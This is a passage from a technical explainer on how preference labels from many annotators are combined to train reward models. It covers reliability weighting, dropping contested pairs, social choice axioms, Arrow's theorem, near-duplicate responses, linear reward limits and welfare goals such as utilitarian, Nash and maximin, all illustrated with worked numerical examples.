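so a larger m means that the preferred response needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) set m according to how one-sided the vote is. If k of n annotators choose A, then

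m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. A 60–40 vote gives 0.2. Combined with majority labels on the career question, the margins are 0.2 for both of A's wins and 1 for B's win over C. A still comes first, but the fit now puts B further above C than A is above B. Some of the information that majority voting discards therefore returns, in the size of the gaps. A margin can't tell the developer which response should win, because the label alone fixes the direction.

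Collecting new votes for old datasets would have been expensive, so Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3 70B, judge each pair ten times and used its answers as the vote. To test the reward model, they had three people estimate how many out of ten users would prefer each response in 150 pairs from six datasets, then compared the average estimates with the model's predictions. The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on the 106 pairs whose prompts allowed several good answers, but barely changed on the 44 with a single correct answer, going from 0.802 to 0.799.

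These gains are modest, and the test was small. Each dataset contributed only 25 pairs, and the correlation improved on three datasets, fell on two and stayed the same on one. The votes also came from sampling one model repeatedly, and its answers may vary in different ways than those of ten people. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic votes can misrepresent groups of users, and they offer the method for developers who can't afford to collect real votes.

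### Weighting annotators by reliability

Reliability weighting assumes that some annotators may be careless. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a model in which an annotator either pays attention and labels according to an ideal preference, or labels at random. A developer who knew which annotators were careless would ignore their labels.

Developers usually don't know how accurate each annotator is, so they estimate the annotators' accuracy and the true labels together. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, adapt a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The algorithm estimates the true label of each pair, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate, and then re-estimates each annotator's accuracy by how often their labels match the estimated ones. It repeats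 both steps until the estimates settle. The researchers drop pairs that come out as ties.

They then reduce the influence of pairs on which reliable annotators still disagree. A measure called entropy gives each pair a consistency s, which is 1 if the weighted vote is unanimous and 0 if it is evenly split. The loss for the pair is multiplied by

½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. A 3–2 vote among equally reliable annotators has a consistency of only 0.03. But tanh is never negative here, so even an evenly split pair keeps half the maximum weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks.

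They also say that the "true" preference is a statistical device and needn't be the one correct answer. The estimated accuracies, which are meant to help remove noise, nevertheless treat consistent disagreement as error. Suppose the two camps from the career question disagree on a little over a fifth of all prompts, and everyone agrees on the rest apart from occasional slips. The larger camp might come out as 95% reliable and the smaller one as 75%. In this kind of model an annotator with reliability q has a voting weight of log(q / (1 − q)), which is 2.94 for the larger camp and 1.10 for the smaller, so one member of the larger camp outvotes two members of the smaller. On a contested prompt, the merged label from a panel of three favours A, the larger camp's choice, unless all three annotators come from the smaller camp. A therefore wins in 93.6% of cases, compared with 64.8% under a simple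 majority.

The same thing can happen when each pair has only one label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight representing the probability that its label reports the true preference rather than the opposite. The method can learn these weights only by assuming that most comparisons are reliable and discounting the ones that don't fit. On the career question, it would discount the labels of the forty per cent.

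Developers can avoid much of this problem by measuring reliability on golden questions, whose answers they already know. An annotator who gets the arithmetic right and reads the instructions then keeps full weight on career advice, whichever view they hold. Even for factual questions, weighting isn't always worthwhile. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a simple majority vote among 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators did better than models like Dawid and Skene's.

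### Dropping contested pairs

The last procedure is to discard contested pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a pipeline with three annotators per pair that discards any pair with less than 70% agreement. A 2–1 vote is 67% agreement, so the pipeline keeps only unanimous pairs.

On the career question, three random annotators agree about A and B only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), so the filter removes 72% of these comparisons. Of those that remain, 77% favour A, which makes the consensus look much stronger than the population's 60–40 split. All the comparisons between B and C survive, so they outnumber the comparisons of A with either rival by more than three to one. A BT model fitted to the remaining data puts A about 0.33 ahead of B. The filter has reversed the default ranking, although the developer may have thought of it as routine cleaning.

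Filtering can still improve scores on a benchmark. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small language model to label preference data for a larger one. With OPT models, training on the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about gave an average accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 66.7% for all of its labels and 65.7% for human labels. The filter used a model's confidence rather than annotators' votes. Accuracy was measured as agreement with a single "gold" reward, so the test couldn't show whether a minority's view had been lost.

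Discarding examples that annotators disagree on can remove much of the data. Annotators disagreed on nearly half of HateXplain's training posts, and Ali and colleagues would have kept only about one response in seven if they had required full agreement. A model trained on the remaining data still has to answer contested prompts after release, and it will do so by generalizing from the easy ones.

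### When one merged label is right

Merging several labels into one makes sense when the votes are evidence about a fact that someone can check, such as the correct dose of a painkiller. Theorists call voting of this kind epistemic voting, and Bachmann and colleagues list it among the social choice problems that arise in AI development.

Reliability weighting is most useful for factual questions. Suppose a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time and two laypeople who are right 60% of the time judge a drug dose independently. Their majority is right about 82% of the time, so counting the three votes equally is worse than asking the pharmacist alone. With weights based on accuracy, the pharmacist outvotes the other two. Dropping split pairs is also reasonable for factual questions if the pairs aren't worth the effort of checking, though the developer should check that the filter isn't removing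 all the hard questions.

Evidence about how people chose their labels can help show why they disagree. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words behind their decisions. Among pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58% had highlighted largely the same words. These pairs had apparently read the post the same way but applied different thresholds for calling it hateful, so a merged label would present one group's threshold as a fact.

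The clearest symptom of merging labels that should have stayed separate is a reward model that gives confident scores on divided items. To check for this, a developer needs a few hundred test pairs with perhaps 20 individual labels each, sorted by how evenly people split. On pairs that divide people 60–40, a model that reflects individual opinion should give the preferred response a probability of about 0.6. If the model being tested gives about 0.8 both there and where nearly everyone agrees, its scores don't reflect the disagreement. A model with this problem can still be more accurate by the ordinary measure. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on MultiPref, the model trained on merged labels had the higher accuracy but gave an average probability of 0.82 on the most divisive pairs.

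## Choosing a rule by the properties it must satisfy

On the career question, pooling every label puts B first, while merging the labels by a large enough majority vote puts A first. A developer who compares the two procedures by their winners will probably pick the one whose answer they already liked. Social choice theorists instead write down the requirements, called axioms, that any acceptable rule must meet for every possible set of votes, and then work out which rules meet them.

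*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* argues that this method suits cases where annotators hold different values. In those cases there is no shared truth to recover, so the developer needs another reason to accept the result. The fact that the rule satisfies a list of properties can be that reason.

The table shows how the two procedures do when each response can have any score and the developer knows the true win rates.

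| Property | What it requires | Pooled labels (Borda) | Majority labels (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, or Pareto optimality | If every annotator prefers one response to another, it must score higher | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, the reward must reproduce it | No | Yes |
| Condorcet consistency | A response that beats every other by majority must come first, even if the rest form a cycle | No | Yes |
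| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two responses must depend only on how annotators rank those two | No | No |
| Robustness to near-duplicates | Adding a near-copy of a response must barely change any score | No | No |

Unanimity is hard to object to when annotators report what they want, but less suitable for factual questions such as the dose of a painkiller, where everyone can be wrong. The majority properties are more contentious. Any Condorcet-consistent rule must put A first on the career question, and it must also leave the Pell Grant out of the admissions assistant's answers because 80% of the customers prefer that. A developer who adopts Condorcet consistency accepts both results in advance. In return, other people can examine the property itself without knowing which response it will favour next.

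### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some attractive properties can't go together. Suppose that at least two annotators rank at least three responses, in any order they like, and that a rule turns every possible set of rankings into one collective ranking. No such rule satisfies all three of these conditions:

- unanimity
- independence of irrelevant alternatives
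- no dictator, meaning that no single annotator's preferences always become the group's.

Reward models fall under the theorem because their scores rank the responses to a prompt. Any procedure that turns annotators' rankings into scores, and works for any set of rankings, must violate at least one condition. The standard fit violates independence. For example, if annotators compare only A and B, A scores 0.41 higher. When C is added, B scores 0.31 higher, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Majority voting on each pair satisfies all three conditions, but it sometimes produces a cycle, which no set of scores can represent.

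The theorem shows that every rule fails on some set of rankings, not that aggregation is hopeless or that all rules are equally flawed. A developer may not have a set of rankings on which the chosen rule fails. For example, if each annotator has an ideal answer length and likes responses less the further they are from it, majority preferences never form a cycle. Both camps on the career question fit this pattern if A is the shortest response and C the longest, and the majority ranking there is consistent.

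Arrow also assumed that the rule uses only rankings. If annotators gave ratings that meant the same thing for everyone, the developer could average them and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also concerns a single collective ranking, so it does not directly limit a policy that divides its probability among several responses.

### Paraphrases that act as extra candidates

A rule without independence lets the list of candidates influence the result. Some influence may be justified, since a unanimous preference for B over C is evidence about B. But the result should not depend on how many ways a language model happened to phrase A, because that number is unrelated to what people want.

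Suppose the candidates include four interchangeable wordings of A, along with B and C. Annotators split evenly between any two wordings of A. Each wording then has a Borda score of

(3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.54

while B has

(4 × 0.4 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.52

so A now ranks first. (With three wordings, A and B tie at 0.55.) The fitted reward model puts A about 0.07 ahead, where B used to lead by 0.31. Even if the base model still gives each of the three kinds of answer a third of the time, a policy trained at β = 5 now produces A 58% of the time, up from 18%.

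Halpern and colleagues explain why this is likely to happen with language models. A model concentrates its probability on a few kinds of answer and varies the wording, so the number of versions that reach annotators depends on how the developer sampled and filtered them. Paraphrases are harder to merge than exact copies. Using majority labels doesn't solve the problem. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so each response wins once. If the developer adds a paraphrase of A, C beats both versions and comes first with two wins.

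Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define this requirement formally in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. For any tolerance, however small, there must be some distance within which two responses count as near-copies. Adding a near-copy of an existing response must then change no existing score by more than the tolerance, and the scores of the two near-copies must differ by no more than the tolerance. They prove that the standard fit fails this test, even with true win rates and a penalty on large scores.

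Their remedy gives each response y a weight, w(y), equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other candidate. Each pair then adds

−w(y) × w(z) × P(y over z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))

to the loss, once in each order, and the penalty on squared scores uses the same weights. In one example, three candidates sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the last one arrives, the pair has weights of 0.025 and 0.395, and the other two candidates drop only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The two copies together count for little more than the original did. In the career example, the four wordings of A would share a single weight of about a third, and B would return to first place.

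All of this depends on how the developer measures distance. Procaccia and colleagues use embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that similar texts have similar numbers. Response C is a muddled version of B, so an embedding might place the two close together and leave much of the space to A. With the weighted loss, B ranks first only if C's weight is above 0.2, the same threshold that applied to C's share of the sample. The choice of embedding can therefore decide the winner, much as the sampling did. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers using the method don't have to hunt for duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close.

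The guarantee also assumes that annotators' opinions change gradually with distance in the embedding space. This assumption could fail if the embedding placed "You should quit" and "you shouldn't quit" close together because their wording is nearly the same, even though they give opposite advice.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated annotators with different levels of interest in food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the topic that the standard model scored highest from romance to art, while the weighted model's scores hardly changed. The researchers note that the experiment doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice. They also suggest grouping similar responses before applying the weights, because real datasets tend to use each response in only one comparison.

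### Rankings that a reward model cannot express

Real reward models compute scores from features of the text instead of setting each score freely, so they cannot produce some rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) illustrates this with three candidates that have values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. The feature could be length, with the candidates labeled A, B and C from shortest to longest. A linear reward multiplies each value by a weight w, so the scores are 0, w and 2w. The ranking is C, B, A if w is positive and A, B, C if w is negative. The other four possible rankings, including both that put B first, are unavailable.

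With the same labels and loss, free scores put B first on the career question, but scores based only on length put A first. The best-fitting weight on length is about −0.58, which puts B 0.58 behind A. The sixty per cent's preferred answer comes first only because B's length is between those of the other two.

A second feature would let B take any place in the ranking, as long as the three responses no longer lay on one line. More generally, d features are enough to express every ranking of d + 1 responses, unless the responses all lie in fewer than d dimensions. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of features, so they can usually express any ranking of three responses to one prompt. But one set of weights has to rank the responses to every prompt, and a training set contains far more responses than the embedding has features.

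### How training can reverse a unanimous judgment

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies rewards that are linear over a fixed embedding, as when developers replace a pretrained model's last layer with a linear one and train only that layer. The paper assumes that each annotator's ranking fits some linear reward, so any difficulty must come from combining the rankings. Its main theorem is that the fitted reward can still violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry (BT) loss and the other convex losses that developers normally use, in which the penalty rises at least as steeply for large errors as for small ones.

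The proof needs only two features. For illustration, call them directness and clarity.

| Response | Directness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

Sixty per cent of annotators like directness and care four times as much about clarity, so they rank X over Y over Z. The other forty per cent want less directness and don't care about clarity, so they rank the responses in reverse. Every pair splits 60–40, and the best BT fit spaces the scores evenly, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. The values in the directness column are also evenly spaced, so the fit gives directness a weight of 0.27 and clarity a weight of zero.

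Now add a slightly altered copy of each response. Let the copy of Z, called Z′, be 0.01 less direct than Z and 0.005 clearer. The larger group loses 0.01 on directness but gains 0.02 on clarity, and the smaller group gains from the drop in directness, so everyone prefers Z′ to Z. Such small changes barely move the fitted weights. Since almost all the weight is still on directness, Z′ gets a lower score than Z. This breaks majority consistency as well, because the larger group's ranking is the majority ranking and the fit fails to reproduce it. (Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof contains an incorrect set of weights, which can be corrected without losing the result.)

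*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure in terms of a budget. When annotators disagree, the loss penalises large gaps between scores, so the model has a limited budget for separating responses. Comparisons that occur often, or between very different responses, have the most influence on how the model uses it. The unanimous vote between Z and Z′ has little effect because it is one of fifteen comparisons and the two responses are almost identical.

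Majority labels restore pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can express the majority ranking, but they don't guarantee unanimity. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that no rule that uses only the winner of each comparison can guarantee it with linear rewards. Such a rule treats a 51–49 vote the same as a 100–0 vote. If the features can't express the whole majority ranking, the rule has to reverse at least one pair, and that pair may be one on which the annotators were unanimous.

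### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

The same paper proposes a rule that has both properties. It combines the Copeland rule with a separate list of unanimous judgments:

1. List every pair of responses on which all annotators agree. The final ranking must respect all of these judgments.
2. Count how many head-to-head majority contests each response wins.
3. Take the response with the most wins and check whether any set of feature weights puts it first while respecting the list. If none does, try the response with the next most wins.
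4. Fix the successful response in first place. Fill second place from the remaining responses in the same way, then third, and so on.

Each check is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The number of checks grows roughly with the square of the number of responses.

Suppose clarity is the only feature on the career question, and B scores 2, A scores 1 and C scores 0. A wins the most majority contests, but no weight can put it first because its score lies between the other two. A positive weight puts B first and respects the unanimous preference for B over C, so the final ranking is B, A, C. The rule overrides the 60–40 preference for A over B because no weight on clarity can satisfy both that preference and the unanimous one.

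The rule also ranks a response first if more than half of annotators do, and it keeps the winning response first if an annotator moves that response up in their ranking. The majority guarantee assumes that the features can express each annotator's ranking. That assumption fails in the clarity example, where 60% of annotators rank A first but it comes second.

The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with annotators on the fewest pairs. It respects unanimity when every ranking is available, but it can violate unanimity when the developer restricts the choice to rankings that a linear reward can produce.

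*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* presents its rule as a theoretical benchmark and doesn't claim that it outperforms existing methods. A developer would also have to estimate from sampled labels which pairs are unanimous, and one mistaken label among a thousand annotators is enough to make a pair no longer count as unanimous.

Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply the axioms to written principles instead of people. If the "voters" are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response will often be better by all three. A violation of unanimity then means the reward model can prefer a response that is worse by every principle the developer wrote down.

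### More flexible rewards and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that using a more flexible reward doesn't remove the worst case. Unanimity can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and a limit on the size of the parameters. Three voters and two features are enough in both cases. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind language models.

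They had more success with changing the data. For two responses, subtract one list of features from the other. The result is an arrow in the embedding space, and its direction determines which annotators prefer which response. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all the arrows have the same length, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including preferences between responses that nobody has compared. (At least two annotators must have different priorities.)

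The proof shows that any reward that breaks the rule can be improved. Suppose the fitted weights rank a pair of responses the opposite way from every annotator. Tilting the weights towards the response everyone prefers, without changing their overall size, brings them closer to each annotator's own weights. If the data is evenly spread, this lowers each annotator's contribution to the loss, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

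Both conditions matter, since unanimity can fail if the directions are even but the lengths vary. The developer can easily equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Evening out the directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalances with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They leave open how many comparisons would be enough, and the number could be very large in an embedding with thousands of dimensions.

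Even perfectly spread data doesn't guarantee pairwise majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether such a guarantee is desirable. Suppose annotators fall into two groups with different feature weights. Majority consistency would require the reward to copy the first group exactly if it makes up 51% of annotators, but to copy the second group exactly if the first group's share falls to 49%. A developer may prefer a reward that shifts gradually as the groups' shares change, which the standard fit tends to produce.

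### Meeting the axioms with slack

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and the data as they are and ask how far a linear reward has to bend to satisfy the axioms. They give each response its own adjustment, called slack:

r(y) = weighted sum of the features of y + slack of y

A linear program then finds the weights and adjustments with the smallest total absolute slack. It requires the winner of every unanimous or majority contest to outscore the loser by a set margin. If the majority preferences contain cycles, the method first drops enough majority contests to break them, but never a unanimous one. The program limits the size of the weights because otherwise it could meet any margin by scaling them up. The resulting reward satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, whatever rankings the annotators gave.

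In the career example with clarity as the only feature and a margin of 0.1, the optimal solution gives clarity a weight of 0.05 and A a slack of 0.15. The scores are 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C, which matches the majority ranking. But the slack applies only to response A. New responses have none, so only the linear part can score them, and that part alone still ranks B above A.

A second version of the program addresses this by adding a penalty for every contest that the linear part alone doesn't get right by the full margin. Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine experiments, in which the members of each five-person group ranked four statements. Each trial combined 500 of these small elections, with 2,000 statements and 768 features. The table shows how often the linear part of each reward, without any slack, reversed a contest.

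| Method | Unanimous contests | Other majority contests | All contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear BT fit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack plus a charge for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The "16.12% reduction" the researchers report is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, from 17.51% to 1.39%. In relative terms, the better version removed about 92% of the violations.

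That is a large improvement on the measure the method was designed for, but the comparison overstates the method's advantage. The percentages cover the same contests the program had to satisfy, so they don't show how well the reward ranks new statements. In addition, the BT model was fitted to the proportions of votes rather than the winner of each contest. And since the majority in a panel of five often differs from the population's majority, a method that reproduces nearly every 3–2 result is partly fitting sampling noise.

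### Whether worst cases matter for large networks

The impossibility results fix the model first and then construct data on which it fails. A larger model could handle that data but would fail on some other dataset. The constructed datasets also grow quickly with the size of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy's proof uses 8 responses for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for one of degree 10. For a one-hidden-layer network with 100 units, it uses a dataset that no developer will collect by accident, with about 1.5 million responses all compared with one another.

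The reversals in these proofs are also very small. Each involves two nearly identical responses, because the proofs start from a tie and change it slightly. In the example with directness and clarity, Z scores about 0.003 above Z′. At β = 5, the policy would favour Z by a little over 1%, which no user would notice. The proofs also assume a fixed embedding, which Halpern and colleagues describe as a special case that is convenient to analyse. Most large reward models train the embedding along with the final layer.

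The evidence from real data is less reassuring. The linear BT fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous contests in the Habermas Machine data, which was not designed to produce reversals. Some of those reversals may have been right, since five people can all favour the less popular of two statements by chance, which happens about 1% of the time if the population splits 60–40. Still, a developer who trains only a final layer on a frozen embedding has reason to check for reversals. None of these studies measured how often a large, fully trained reward model makes them. Developers can test their own model by holding back a few hundred pairs on which many annotators all agreed and counting how often the model disagrees. If the errors share a feature, such as an unusually short answer, more comparisons that vary that feature may help.

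Near-duplicates are the more pressing problem for large networks, because the failure occurs even when a network can give every response its own score. Greater capacity only makes the network fit the distorted win rates more closely. Developers can test for this too, by grouping paraphrased responses to a sample of prompts, keeping one from each group, and retraining the reward model. If the preferred kind of answer changes although the annotators' opinions haven't, the number of paraphrases determined the result.

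## Choosing a welfare goal and the data it needs

A rule can satisfy unanimity and every majority property and still leave people badly off, because those properties depend on how people rank the options and ignore how much each person gains or loses. For example, following the majority keeps the Pell Grant out of the admissions assistant's answers, no matter how much low-income students would have gained from its being mentioned. A developer who cares about the size of gains and losses needs a welfare function, a formula that combines each person's benefit into one measure of how good an outcome is for the group. The formula they choose determines what data they have to collect.

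### Average, worst-off and product

A person's utility is a number that measures how much they benefit from a response. Work on preference training mostly combines utilities in one of three ways.

| Goal | What the developer maximises | What must mean the same for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Average utility | The units, so that one person's gain can outweigh another's loss |
| Maximin | Utility of the worst-off group | The levels, so that one group can be worse off than another |
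| Nash | Product of everyone's utilities | The zero point, though units can differ |

Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, so the utilitarian goal ranks them equally. The Nash goal ranks the first higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1, and so does maximin.

Doubling all of one person's utilities doubles every response's product and leaves the winner unchanged, so the Nash goal doesn't need people's utilities to be in common units. But it needs a meaningful zero, because a response that gives anyone a utility of zero has a product of zero, however much everyone else likes it.

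One formula covers all three goals. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, add up

weight × utility^ρ / ρ

over everyone affected. At ρ = 1 and with equal weights this is the average. At ρ = 0 a logarithm replaces the power, and the total ranks outcomes the way the product does. As ρ becomes very negative, the lowest utility dominates and the formula approaches maximin. A developer can therefore choose a moderate priority for the worst-off instead of an absolute one.

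### The same votes from two populations

Two populations could produce the votes on the career question:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population, larger group (60%) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First population, smaller group (40%) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Second population, larger group (60%) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second population, smaller group (40%) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

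If annotators always choose the response they prefer, every win rate is the same in both populations, so any rule that uses only the votes must pick the same response in both. But B has the higher average in the first population and A in the second, so the rule picks the response with the lower average in one of them.

Maximin picks B in both populations, because B gives the worse-off group 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while the other responses give it 0. This result doesn't follow from the votes alone either. If the smaller group in the second population valued A, B and C at 0.5, 1 and 0.9, it would vote as before, but maximin would pick A.

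A policy can also write A on some occasions and B on others. In the second population, each goal calls for a different mixture:

| Goal | How often the policy writes A | Larger group's utility | Smaller group's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Nash | 56% | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Maximin | 17% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first population the choice of goal hardly matters, because all three have the policy write B more than 90% of the time.

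### What counts as zero

These utilities are set to 0 for each group's least favourite response. A reward model fitted to comparisons has no such zero point, because only the differences between its scores matter. The developer could instead measure each group's gain over the base model, which writes the three responses equally often. In the second population, A is then worth 0.63 to the larger group and −0.17 to the smaller, while B is worth −0.27 and 0.13. Maximin now picks A, because A's lowest value (−0.17) is higher than B's (−0.27). The Nash goal no longer works, because multiplying the groups' gains is not meaningful when some are negative. Only the utilitarian comparison is unaffected, with A still 0.42 ahead of B.

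Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove a general version of this. They divide people into types with similar preferences. More than one set of rewards for these types can fit the same votes, and they show that, under mild technical conditions, only weighted averages of the types' rewards give the same ranking whichever set is the true one. They conclude that maximin and Nash don't define a proper training goal, but accept that the choice is ultimately social and political and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

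Their proof shows that maximin needs information that comparisons lack, not that protecting the worst-off is the wrong aim. A developer can get a zero point for each group's scores from another source, or measure each group's loss relative to its own favourite response, which economists call regret. Adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't change its regret. In the first population, the largest regret is 1 under A and 0.1 under B. In the second, it is 0.3 under A and 0.9 under B. Minimising the largest regret therefore picks B in the first population and A in the second, as averaging does.

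Averaging also requires measuring everyone's preferences in a common unit, which is difficult. Methods based on the Bradley-Terry (BT) model estimate how much a person cares from how consistently they choose, so a naturally decisive person appears to have more at stake than someone who hesitates.

### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much welfare is lost by working from comparisons alone. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each annotator follows the BT model, with a score for each response equal to η (β in the paper) times its utility to that annotator. A higher η makes choices follow utilities more closely. At η = 5, if two responses differ in utility by 0.1, an annotator picks the one with higher utility 62% of the time. If they differ by 1, the annotator does so 99% of the time.

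Such noise is useful because inconsistent choices reveal weak preferences. At η = 5, the first population would choose A over B 38% of the time and the second 67%, so the two populations' votes would no longer be identical. As η rises, annotators come to pick their favourite almost every time, and this information disappears.

Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each annotator makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

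(η / 2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

even with unlimited annotators. The bound is about 1.1 at η = 1, 2.5 at η = 5 and 5 at η = 10. At η = 5, then, some population exists for which even the best method delivers only about 40% of the achievable average.

The proof uses an example with one excellent response among many mediocre ones. In it, about 20% of people value the excellent response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Its average value is 0.20, against 0.08 for any other response. At η = 5, the smaller group picks it over another response 99% of the time and the larger group 38%, or 50% overall. The smaller group's preference is ten times as strong, but its chance of picking the response is only four times as far from 50%, because the logistic curve flattens out. Every pair of responses splits 50–50, so a method can find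 the best one only by luck.

Several comparisons per annotator could expose the small group. Even then, the bound applies to any rule that gives no more than an equal share of probability to a response that loses to every rival by majority. Borda is such a rule. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains directly on pairwise preferences, matches the bound. (Its name refers to Nash's work on games, not to the product of utilities.)

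Standard RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, the policy settles on the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the bound above, which is 6.4 at η = 5. This is still better than Borda's infinite distortion in the classical results, which assume annotators choose without noise.

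With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially in η. An example adapted from the proof, with η = 5, has three responses, D, E and F. Three per cent of people value E at 1 and the other two responses at 0. The remaining 97% value F at 1, D at 0.2 and E at 0. The developer shows annotators F about 150 times as often as D or E, so nearly all the comparisons that involve D or E are against F. E wins 3.6% of its comparisons with F and D wins 3.2%, so the reward model scores E above D, although people prefer D to E 71% of the time. If the base model almost never writes F, the penalty keeps the policy away from it, and training moves nearly all the probability to E. Users get an average utility of 0.03 when they could have had 0.19. At η = 10, a similar but more lopsided example leaves them with less than 1% of the utility they could have had. If the developer chooses the two responses in each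 pair jointly instead of independently, distortion has no limit.

The exponential result depends on annotators seeing responses very different from those the base model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match, so it is a sensible precaution to sample comparisons from the model to be trained. Researchers haven't settled how pessimistic to be about RLHF, and the title of one 2026 follow-up cited by Halpern and colleagues describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

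Survey data suggest that sensitivity to sampling also arises in practice. Shirali and colleagues used a choice model to estimate the utilities behind answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center questions. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than a quarter of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. These figures are approximate because the utilities are estimates.

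Distortion figures also need careful reading because they depend on where the utility scale sets zero, although the utilitarian goal doesn't. Picking B in the second population gives a ratio of 0.60 to 0.18, or 3.3. If everyone's utilities were 1 higher, the ratio would be 1.4, even though the mistake would change each person's utility by the same amount as before.

### What richer data can reveal

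A developer can reduce the unavoidable loss by asking annotators for more than one comparison each, or for something other than a comparison.

| Data | What they add | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two comparisons per annotator | Whether an even split comes from indifference or from opposed groups | Requires an identifier for each annotator |
| Best of three | How many people like a response most | Annotators must read more text per label |
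| Ratings or percentages | How strongly people say they feel | People use scales differently |
| Response time | A hint of how strongly people feel | Also reflects reading speed and difficult text |
| Group or individual identity | How preferences vary between people | Requires consent, and groups can be divided internally |

Halpern and colleagues describe two theoretical studies of the first option, both of which assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. With one comparison per annotator, a developer can't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, and so doesn't know which response an egalitarian goal would favour. With two comparisons per annotator, the developer can work out the whole mix of types in the population and then optimise any welfare function. This depends heavily on the assumption about features, because it also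 fixes each person's zero point.

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels to correct DPO. They train a model to predict how often one annotator would choose the first response in both of two comparisons. Applied to the same comparison twice, that model shows how much the chance of choosing a response varies between annotators, which is the quantity a retest measures. Nobody has to label the same pair twice, because the model generalises from other pairs. The corrected method predicts the vote share as

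σ(h) + (α / 2) × σ″(h) × V

where h is the average gap in reward, V is its variance across people, σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function and α sets the strength of the correction. When opinions vary widely, a given vote share then implies a larger average gap. In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise with a lower average reward, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average at α = 1 and did so more clearly at α = 2.

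They also consider a much richer dataset, in which one member of every type labels every pair. A simple calculation then recovers the average exactly. If choices follow the BT model,

chance that all types choose A / chance that all choose B = exp(sum of the types' reward gaps)

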